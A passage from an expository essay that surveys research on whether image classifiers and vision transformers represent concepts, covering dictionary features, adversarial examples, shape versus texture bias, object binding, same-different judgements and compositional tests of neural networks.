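Dictionaries also tend to split one category into several items. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an item for grass may be active on only some patches of a lawn, while other items cover the rest. The paper traces this partly to the training objective, which treats each patch separately. Shuffling all the patches of a photograph would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not favour an item that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered parts of it.

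Their remedy splits each patch's description into one part that should be similar in neighbouring patches and another for local detail. Training penalises the squared differences between neighbours in the first part. If an item has the values 1, 0 and 1 on three patches in a row, the squared differences add up to 2, whereas for 1, 1 and 1 they add up to 0.

Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels. For each category that people had outlined, they compared the best single dictionary item with a linear probe, which can use every unit in the layer. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most instances and raises few false alarms. The ostrich unit with 90 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms would score only 0.15. With one common type of dictionary, the best items reached 57.5 per cent of the probe's score on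 average. The new method raised this to 65.4 per cent, though it copied the activations less accurately. The layer therefore contained a good deal of information about these categories that no single item captured.

Such comparisons are relevant to Freiesleben's first condition. To test the second, a researcher would have to change an item's value, rebuild the activations from the dictionary and run the rest of the network on the result.

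### Categories with several dimensions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each concept occupies a small region with several dimensions, which may be why categories seem to split when researchers look for a single direction for each. The paper's dictionaries consist of blocks of directions. Only a few blocks are active at once, but the values inside an active block can vary freely. The overall size of these values shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show which variety of it is present.

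Earlier researchers had found that InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of curve detectors, units that each respond to curves facing a particular way. In a simplified version, the layer represents a curve facing the angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A detector that points towards 0 degrees then gives 1 for a curve at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees, so it takes several detectors to cover every angle. A single block with two dimensions can cover them all, because the point is always at distance 1 from the origin and its angle shows which way the curve faces. Fel and colleagues found a single block in InceptionV1 that stayed active for curves at every angle, though its real shape is more complicated than a circle.

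They also trained such dictionaries on DINOv3 and found that each block used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed sixteen. Blocks of two to four directions also gave the shortest description of the activations, partly because fewer active items have to be listed. Identifying 4 active blocks among 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while identifying 12 active directions among 3,000 takes about 110, although both methods also require the same 12 numbers. A single block was generally a better detector of an ImageNet category than a single direction.

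A network does not necessarily use a description just because it is short. Fel and colleagues describe their evidence from DINOv3 as purely statistical. To see what changing a block does, they asked an image generator for a pretzel and set its "pretzel" block to different values, which produced different kinds of pretzel. Freiesleben's second condition requires this sort of evidence, but here it comes from an image generator, not a classifier.

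A network could also use both blocks and directions to encode a category. In a classifier's final layer, "ostrich" is a single direction, but earlier layers could have a block for ostriches, in which one dimension separates them from cranes and the others encode pose or lighting. This would fit Buckner's account, in which a representation can tolerate nuisance variation without deleting it.

However, finding a block does not show where a category ends. One block in DINOv3 varies smoothly from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets, with no boundary between them, although they have separate labels in ImageNet. A classifier trained on those labels would have to add a boundary, and one trained on broader labels might never do so.

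## Whether classifiers respond to objects or to accompanying cues

After researchers find the direction or block that a network uses for ostriches, they still have to learn what in a picture activates it. Ordinary photographs tend to show ostriches on savannah, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the direction or block responds to the bird or the savannah. They therefore make pictures that show an object without its usual cues, or the cues without the object. The most puzzling of these pictures look to people like ordinary photographs of something other than an ostrich.

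### Photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich"

Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper also compared units with random directions, took photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published examples "ostrich". For each photograph $x$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce this label:

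$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{so that} \quad f(x + r) = \text{ostrich}$$

Every pixel value also had to stay between 0 and 1. No formula solves this problem for a deep network, so the researchers approximated the answer by adjusting the pixels to lower the sum of the network's loss for the label "ostrich" and a penalty on the size of the change. Over 64 randomly chosen examples, the average change was 0.0065, less than 2 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

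They called such pictures adversarial examples and made one from every picture they tried, in every network they studied, including networks that read handwritten digits and one that had learned from unlabeled YouTube images. Random noise is much less harmful. One digit network still read about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely make them out, but much fainter deliberate changes made it fail every time.

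Changes designed for one network also had some effect on others. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on one half of a set of 60,000 images of digits and a third network on the other half. Changes designed for the first network made it misclassify every test digit. The second network misclassified 26.2 per cent of the same altered digits and the third 5.9 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under random noise of similar strength. When the researchers made the changes about 60 per cent larger, these error rates rose to 98 and 43 per cent. The smaller changes therefore depended mostly on peculiarities of one network, while the larger ones also affected something the networks had in common.

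### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, starting from a classifier that only computes a weighted sum. Suppose the ostrich score's lead over the crane score is a weighted sum of AlexNet's 150,528 input numbers, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each input that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowering each of the others by 0.007 adds 0.00007 to the lead per input, or 10.5 in total. A lead of −5 becomes 5.5, and the probability of "ostrich" rises from 0.007 to 0.996.

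In general, changing $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ each can move the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically move the lead by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 in this example, which is why random noise has so little effect.

A deep network behaves like a single weighted sum as long as the same rectified units stay active. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to make adversarial examples in one step. They worked out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then changed every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the loss. A change of 0.007 made one ImageNet classifier label a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. On the task of telling threes from sevens, a larger change raised a simple linear classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent,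 so the weakness does not come from depth.

Training networks on adversarial examples makes them more resistant, but only up to a point. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinary network labelled 94.1 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.7 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. A network trained against such attacks labelled 87.8 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 61.6 per cent under the same attack, but only 14.2 per cent when the attacker could change each value by up to 16 levels.

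### A façade or a real pattern

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind the labels. They compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts, because it works well on natural pictures but fails on pictures that would rarely occur naturally. On this reading, the ostrich score does not reflect a concept of an ostrich. However, the arithmetic shows only that many small changes can add up, not what the weights respond to, which might be something that real ostrich photographs have in common.

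Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it often is. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. If $y$ is 1 for ostriches and −1 for cranes, and $f(x)$ measures the feature in picture $x$, then the feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. They call it robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change permitted to each picture.

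Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of +2 brightness levels in every ostrich photograph and −2 in every crane photograph. The pattern is useful because it separates the two perfectly. But it is not robust, because a change of 3 levels, which nobody would notice, turns +2 into −1. The same change would barely affect the contrast between an ostrich's neck and the sky, which might be 150 levels.

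To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seemed mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, alter it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat", though a person would still plainly see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs. If the alterations had exploited only the first network's quirks, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats.

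A network trained on altered pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels still labelled 63.3 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3. A later analysis found a small effect from visible traces of the labelled object, such as a cat, in the altered pictures, but a second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that these traces explain the result. In that version, every picture from one category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "horse". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs horses. The network trained on these pictures still got 43.7 per cent right, and Crawford and colleagues got 33.4 per cent when they repeated the experiment.

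The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in natural photographs of the category. If someone alters a photograph of a teapot in this way until a network labels it "ostrich", the label is wrong, but the network may have correctly detected a pattern that usually accompanies ostriches. Training rewarded using such patterns just as it rewarded using necks, so anyone who derives content from training cannot dismiss them as noise. The ostrich score might be partly about these patterns, much as the savannah detector's score is about grassland.

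Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that not every adversarial example works this way. To tell the two kinds apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. These networks should also respond to an alteration that uses a pattern in the data, but hardly respond to one that exploits a flaw in the first network's weights, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

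When the attacker could change each pixel value by only one level, 64 per cent of the successful alterations moved the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories. When the limit was 8 levels, only 0.2 per cent did. Some alterations were designed not to affect the other networks. Networks trained on these did no better than guessing on ordinary pictures, and slight random cropping, rotation or colour changes restored the original label in about 86 per cent of cases. The comparison to a façade fits these alterations fairly well, but not most of the larger ones.

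### Signal, noise and artefact

Even a pattern that reliably predicts "ostrich" may not be a property of ostriches. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, distinguishes artefacts from both signal and noise. An artefact carries information, but it depends as much on how the input is processed as on the input itself. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light came from, though there was no glowing ring in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged shapes Buckner saw predicted that forest perfectly, but they were not a property of it.

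Some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might be artefacts of the network's own processing. Convolution might produce a characteristic disturbance when applied to images of loose feathers, and later layers might learn to use it. A second convolutional network could learn to use the same disturbance, so transfer between similar networks does not rule this out. But Buckner warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

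Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real properties. One is to classify the patterns and trace each type to the design choice that produces it, as engineers did for the checkerboard patterns in generated images. Another is triangulation, or checking whether a pattern also turns up when researchers use very different methods. The third is to intervene and see what else changes. Changing a real property of a thing should have further effects, whereas treating a viewer's migraine would not change the forest they are looking at. These tests still require some judgement, because what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose. A film director who adds lens flares deliberately, for example, does not regard them as flaws.

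Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the fragile patterns, though useful to networks trained with labels, were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust patterns carried over much better. Li and colleagues concluded that the fragile patterns are more like shortcuts peculiar to one way of training.

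This is some evidence that they are artefacts, but a real pattern could give the same result. A pattern of two brightness levels is of little use to a network that learns to fill in missing patches, so the network may not keep it even if it comes from the barbs of real feathers. To test whether it comes from the feathers, one could photograph ostriches before and after a moult and see whether the pattern changed.

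### Whether people can guess the machine's label

Buckner also reports that Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people meaningless-looking images that networks had labeled confidently. When asked which label a computer would choose, people did well above chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish this from what the things are. A person can say that a cloud looks like an ostrich without believing that it is one, but a plain classifier has only one score for both looking like an ostrich and being one.

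This makes some of the networks' mistakes seem less strange, and it fits the view that classifiers perceive without thinking. It is also harder now to say that the ostrich score is about ostriches and not about looking like one. But the images in this experiment had visible patterns, and people chose from labels that the researchers offered, so we can infer little from it about the altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues, in which people saw nothing unusual. Another study that Buckner cites found that altered photographs could mislead people who saw them only briefly, so human vision may have a weak version of the same sensitivity.

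### Shape against texture

Other experiments use visible changes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the colours and textures of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

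Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9 per cent, and ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network, 22.1 per cent. A network that labels cats mainly by their fur has a state that covaries with cats in ordinary photographs, but that state might be better described as being about fur.

Convolution does not make a preference for texture inevitable. After training on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that replacing convolution with the kind of attention used in transformers made little difference. It also distinguished the shape information a network represents from the information it uses to choose a label.

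Later researchers have found problems with the test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the images often contained more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) started with white backgrounds and gradually restored their texture, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the texture returned. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

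Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself because a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the pictures are also hard for people to recognise. People's answers about the textures scored only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

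Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed pictures with separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture. The shapes came from ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. They scored each picture by the reciprocal of the correct label's rank among all the network's labels, so a correct label ranked first scored 1 and one ranked fourth scored 0.25. They averaged these scores separately for shapes and textures, then divided the texture average by the sum of the two averages. This texture share was 0.49 for ResNet-50, whereas its texture preference on the mixed pictures had been 0.77. OpenCLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 both did better on shapes than on textures.

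The new test better measures what a network can recognise, but it no longer pits shape against texture, as the picture of a cat with elephant skin did. It therefore can't show which one a network would rely on when they conflict. The test does undermine the claim that classifiers use only texture. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be better at recognising both shape and texture.

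### How the parts fit together

"Shape" can mean the curve of a beak or the way beak, neck, body and legs fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested these separately in AlexNet and VGG-19, another convolutional network. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper about the same work, describes two tests using silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. One rearranged the parts, which kept many of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. People then recognised only 28 per cent of the objects, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The other kept the overall shape but changed the contour on a small scale. People recognised these objects without difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify them. The 2018 paper concluded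 that such networks have no access to global shape.

Burgert and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They cut photographs into squares, shuffled them and measured how much of their accuracy people and networks kept. They also tested photographs with the texture smoothed away.

| | Nine shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
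| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling 36 small squares of each photograph harmed the older network more than it harmed people. Squares that small cut through most local contours, whereas Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes kept many of them. The older network did fairly well with nine larger squares, which leave more of each part whole. The silhouette and photograph results both suggest that it relied heavily on local contours. People did better on the shuffled photographs than on the silhouettes, probably because photographs also show fur, colour and eyes. Better training made the same architecture much less dependent on local contours, and CLIP's results were close to people's.

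These figures don't show whether a network uses the overall arrangement, because a network that ignored it would do just as well after the squares moved. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network that only tallied the contents of the tiles would give both pictures the same label. A network scored a point only if it labelled both pictures in a pair correctly, so guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed for 1 pair in 81.

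ResNet-50 got 17 per cent of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on labels got 24 per cent, while one of the same size trained to match pictures with captions got 78 per cent. The two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best of the 86 models came close to human performance. BagNets, which can use only small patches of a picture, scored between 1 and 6 per cent, even though they labelled 41 to 61 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. A network's ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned how an animal's parts fit together.

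Doshi and colleagues also looked at how the better networks do this. When they stopped patches in certain middle layers of DINOv2 from using information from patches more than one or two places away, the score fell sharply. Blocking nearby patches instead made little difference. The final layers of another high-scoring network represented two wolves made from different tiles more similarly than a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles. In every layer of ResNet-50, the pictures made from the same tiles were represented more similarly than those of the same animal.

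Baker and colleagues' 2018 conclusion therefore holds reasonably well for the networks they tested, but not for the best recent ones. A state that depends on how the parts fit together is more plausibly about wolves than one that depends on patches of fur. But it would still respond to a painting of a wolf, and these test pictures were paintings, so the anagrams do not show whether it represents the animal or its appearance.

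### Backgrounds

The savannah problem arises again with an object's surroundings. In a study that Baker and colleagues mention, Zhu, Xie and Yuille removed the object from each photograph, and networks still chose the correct label more often than chance. Relying on surroundings is not necessarily a fault, since a person might also use dry grass to guess that a distant bird is an ostrich and not a penguin.

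Across the 86 models, the networks that did well on the anagrams also tended to rely more on the foreground than on the background (a correlation of 0.76) and to resist noise better (0.81). The older measure of shape against texture predicted reliance on the foreground much less well (0.32), and stylised training raised that measure with little effect on the anagram score. These correlations suggest that the same networks pass several tests of whether they respond to the object. They do not show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a network ignore backgrounds, because larger and more varied training sets might improve both.

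### Agreement with people about what is similar

A last kind of evidence compares how people and networks judge sets of objects, as in the odd-one-out test that Mahner and colleagues used. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which found that agreement with people depends more on what a network learns from than on how large it is. Burgert and colleagues also cite a finding that even networks that classify distorted pictures well make different mistakes from people. Accuracy alone may not show this difference, because two observers can both be right 90 per cent of the time without ever making the same error.

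People and networks can agree for different reasons, as can two networks. An odd-one-out test could distinguish these reasons by showing, for example, an ostrich on savannah, an ostrich on a beach and a zebra on savannah. A network that relied on the animal would pick the zebra as the odd one out, while one that relied on the landscape would pick the ostrich on the beach.

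## What classifiers can do beyond naming a picture

A network that responds to the animal and not to the landscape may still represent only a kind of animal. Someone watching a flock of ostriches can also think that the one behind the tree is the one that was limping earlier. That thought requires representing an individual, and continuing to represent the same one while the bird moves, turns or disappears from view. A plain classifier's output does not pick out individuals, as Lopes's objection showed. Its inner layers might, and they might also represent relations between objects, or contain parts that could combine into a thought.

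### Following one object

In a 2021 review, Peters and Kriegeskorte described object-labelling networks as tethered to their input. They distinguish seeing stuff from seeing things. Grass is stuff, and summary statistics of its colour and texture are enough to recognise it. Seeing a thing requires picking out one object and representing it separately from everything else.

People use grouping to join the parts of an image that belong to one object, relying on cues such as closeness, similar colour or an edge that continues smoothly. They use completion to fill in the parts of an object that something else hides. In one experiment, people saw a partly covered circle and then had to say whether two other shapes were identical. They answered faster when the two shapes were whole circles, which suggests that they had represented the covered circle as whole.

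An object file is a temporary record that follows one object and stores a few of its properties. In the experiments that provide evidence for it, two shapes each contain a letter, the shapes swap places, and one letter then reappears. People name the letter faster if it is in the same shape as before, so the record has followed the shape rather than its position. The record can also stay about the same object while its contents change. Onlookers who call something in the sky a bird, then a plane, then Superman change their minds about what it is, but they are talking about one object throughout. People can keep only about three or four such records at once, or up to eight if the objects move slowly. Within three or four months of birth, infants show signs of object permanence, the ability to keep representing an object that has gone out of sight.

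A feedforward classifier lacks object files and object permanence by design, because it keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Suppose an ostrich walks behind a tree and comes out on the other side. A classifier that receives the film frame by frame gives a high ostrich score, then a low one, then a high one. It would give the same scores if the first bird stayed behind the tree and a similar one came out. Engineers can add a program that links detections across frames, but that program, not the classifier, then keeps the record.

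Grouping and completion are different, because a single picture contains all the information they require. Peters and Kriegeskorte think feedforward networks are poorly suited to these tasks. They argue that a network of fixed filters would need far too many filters to cover every shape, size, position and overlap, while a network with connections that loop back can assemble an object step by step. But they accept that a feedforward network can memorise the inferences it makes often and extend them somewhat to new cases. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular network groups the parts of an object.

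### Which patches belong together

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision transformers group the patches of a picture by object. They used photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and trained a probe to tell from the activations of two patches whether both lay on the same object.

A weighted sum of the activations can't do this. Suppose that one unit is 1 for every patch of the left-hand bird and −1 for every patch of the right-hand bird. Adding the activations of two patches gives 2 or −2 if they come from the same bird and 0 if they don't, so no single threshold separates the cases. Multiplying them gives 1 for the same bird and −1 for different birds. The most successful probe accordingly used products of activations:

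$$P(\text{same object}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{x}^{\top} W \mathbf{y} + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the activations of the two patches, and training sets the weights in $W$ and the constant $b$.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent on the large version of DINOv2, 84.2 on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9 on CLIP, but only 76.3 on MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. MAE's poor result suggests that grouping comes from how a network is trained and not simply from its architecture. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels is an ordinary classifier, and its layers contain a fair amount of information about where an object ends, even though the labels don't mark this.

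The other tests used DINOv2. A probe that first sorted each patch into a category and then compared the categories did worse, so the network represents more than whether two patches share a category. In a picture of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat, the middle layers mostly kept the cars apart, while later layers grouped them. Li and colleagues also shuffled, among the patches of each picture, the part of the activations that the probe relies on. This lowered the overlap score of a program that used the activations to outline individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Inserting the correct grouping raised the score to 37.0. This suggests that the information is useful, though Li and colleagues do not think it establishes that binding causes better performance.

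Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, showed that a single accuracy figure gives too favourable a picture, because two patches of one object are usually close together. For patches of the same object at a distance $d$, the probability that the probe links them follows

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In one test on DINOv3, the probability was 0.69 for the nearest patches and 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart, with a floor $c$ of about 0.43 and a range $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches. Moving the nearest pairs another 5.5 patches apart would reduce their height above the floor from 0.26 to about 0.10. On a different collection of photographs, the probe correctly linked 97.5 per cent of pairs on the smallest objects but 61.6 per cent on the largest. The head and foot of an ostrich that filled the picture would be only weakly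 connected.

The floor seems to reflect the kind of object. The probe wrongly linked patches of two different objects more often when they were of the same kind, by 12 to 13 percentage points. Comparing the activations directly, without a trained probe, produced only about half of this gap. Two ostriches side by side are therefore harder to separate than an ostrich and a zebra, although a representation of individuals should make it possible to tell two ostriches apart. Hiding part of an object made no difference once Singal had allowed for its size, but linking the visible parts does not show that the network represents the hidden one. Singal found the same pattern in CLIP and almost no grouping in MAE, and did not test a network trained on labels.

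### Same or different

Grouping picks out objects, but many thoughts are about relations between objects. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* contrasts perceptual concepts, which group things by how they look, with relational ones, such as sameness. Classifying new photographs closely resembles the experiments that showed perceptual concepts in animals, such as the one with pigeons and trees. Sameness is harder because it can't be seen in a single object. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* points out that a network would have to describe each of two shapes separately and then compare the descriptions. Yet *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) notes that even honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn to distinguish pairs of identical things from pairs of different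 ones.

Early results for convolutional networks were poor. In *25 years of CNNs*, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016) trained LeNet, from 1989, and GoogLeNet, from 2014, on 20 problems with simple outlined shapes, using 40,000 images per problem. On problems about whether two shapes were identical, LeNet was right 57 per cent of the time and GoogLeNet 50 per cent, the same as guessing. GoogLeNet was almost perfect on problems about position, size or grouping.

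Both networks also did well on three problems that seemed to require comparing shapes. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that the program used to draw the images had left some other clue in them, so they made all the shapes identical, which should have made the problems impossible. The networks did about as well as before. LeNet's score of 98 per cent on a fourth problem fell to 50 when the researchers used larger images. Without these checks, the networks would have seemed able to compare shapes in some cases.

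Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, used the same images for two tasks to rule out the possibility that problems about position had been easier only because of their pictures. Each image contained small patterns of black and white squares. One task was to tell whether two patterns were identical, and the other was to tell whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Networks learned the position task almost immediately in every run. On the identity task, with 20 million training images, more than half the runs never got beyond guessing once the image was more than 60 pixels wide. Wider or deeper networks showed the same trend, but making the patterns larger did not hurt performance.

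Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to subtract one place in the image from another. Suppose that a unit has weights of 1, 2 and 3 for three pixels in one place and −1, −2 and −3 for three pixels in another. If both places contain the pattern 1, 0, 1, the unit gives 4 − 4 = 0, as it does for any two matching patterns. If the second place contains 0, 1, 1, it gives 4 − 5 = −1, and a unit with the opposite signs gives 1. This works for new patterns, but each unit covers only one spacing. Two patterns 4 pixels wide can have about 6,400 spacings in an image 60 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. That would explain why the networks had trouble with larger images but not with larger patterns. A network that worked like this would have a large set of templates, not a general idea of sameness.

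Feedforward networks can learn sameness to some extent, although according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers took such results to show that they could not learn it at all. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) cites later convolutional networks that learned to compare abstract shapes. But it also reports Puebla and Bowers's finding that such networks failed when the new shapes looked very different from those in training, such as arrows instead of closed outlines.

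Some of the difficulty came from the training. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took networks like those that had failed and trained them on ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that gives a low loss on every version. Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\theta$ that give a low loss after a small adjustment to each version $t$:

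$$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

The adjustment uses between four and ten labelled examples, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. With ordinary training, the networks mostly did no better than guessing, even on types of shape they had trained on. With meta-learning on the same images, a network with six convolutional layers scored about 95 per cent on most types of shape that it had never trained on, but it did worse on three types, including arrows. This is good evidence that a convolutional network can learn something fairly general about sameness. However, the method adjusts the network's weights on labelled examples before it answers, whereas a finished classifier has fixed weights.

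### How transformers compare objects

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied both how vision transformers judge sameness and how often they are right. They took networks pretrained in different ways and trained them further on 6,400 images of two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The networks had to judge whether the objects matched in both shape and colour. A harder task showed two pairs of objects and asked whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. Animals and children under six find this task difficult. A third test used realistic scenes of objects on a table, with no further training.

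| Earlier training | Two objects | Realistic scenes | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, on captions | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2, without labels | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| DINO, without labels | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| MAE, on hidden patches | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| None | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every column. The ImageNet classifier learned to compare the simple objects well, but this didn't help it compare realistic ones. Only CLIP could compare both. CLIP had also trained on far more pictures than the other models, so its success may not be due to captions.

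In CLIP's early layers, an object's patches exchanged information mostly with one another. In the middle layers, they began to exchange it with the other object's patches. Lepori and colleagues found that the early layers kept shape and colour in separate parts of activation space. When they replaced one object's colour information with colour information from another image, the network's output changed as if the object had changed colour but kept its shape.

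They also tested whether the comparison depends on familiar colours and shapes. They added the representations of two real colours to make one that no image contains, and inserted it into both objects. The network usually treated the objects as matching. It did not when they inserted random numbers instead, so the comparison is general only within limits. In the task with two pairs, one direction in a middle layer stood for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair made the network treat it as a mismatch. In a control test, adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

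Lepori and colleagues got similar results with DINOv2 but found no such directions for "same" and "different" in the other networks, including the one trained on ImageNet. In all these experiments, a network learned to answer "same" or "different" only because researchers trained it to. An ImageNet classifier that only names pictures never makes the comparison. The tests also cover only whether two objects are of the same kind, not whether they are the same object. Two teapots from one factory would count as the same because they match in shape and colour. Recognising that the teapot on the table is the one that was in the cupboard requires a record of the teapot seen earlier, which none of these networks keeps.

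### Parts that can be reused

People can recombine their ideas, as Evans's generality constraint requires. Jerry Fodor explained this ability by holding that concepts are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and that a concept stays the same from one combination to the next. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of Fodor's requirements into tests. They invented 18 kinds of thing, with names such as "dax" and "blick", and made drawings of them. Each kind combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (oval, rectangle or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy edge. A dax, for example, consisted of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout.

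Lovering and Pavlick tested a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, two CLIP image encoders and two networks with no earlier training. An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into activations. The researchers left the three trained encoders unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of each to assign the 18 names. The ImageNet network was therefore an ordinary classifier with a new final layer.

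One requirement is that concepts apply to the right things. When the researchers changed only one property of a drawing, the networks still named it correctly about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then made colour a misleading clue by giving 99 per cent of the training drawings of each kind the same colour. The three encoders with earlier training still named about 75 per cent of differently coloured drawings correctly, compared with 5.6 per cent by guessing.

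A concept must also stay the same in every combination. Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe to recognise layouts from drawings that all had the same shape and edge, then tested it on other shapes and edges. The probe was right about 75 per cent of the time, and more often when its training drawings were more varied. A representation of "vertical" that stays the same for ovals and rectangles is part of what recombining concepts requires, though here only the probe uses it.

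Fodor's account also implies that one part can be removed without removing the others. To test this, the researchers erased the direction that best separated the layouts. Probes for layout then did little better than guessing, while probes for shape and edge mostly stayed above 75 per cent accuracy. The erasure sometimes damaged the other properties too when the training drawings had little variety, but the networks generally passed the test.

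All five networks failed the last test, of whether the parts cause the answer. With layout erased, a network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a kind that differs only in layout, but the networks still got the layout right far more often than chance. Erasing more directions damaged the other properties too.

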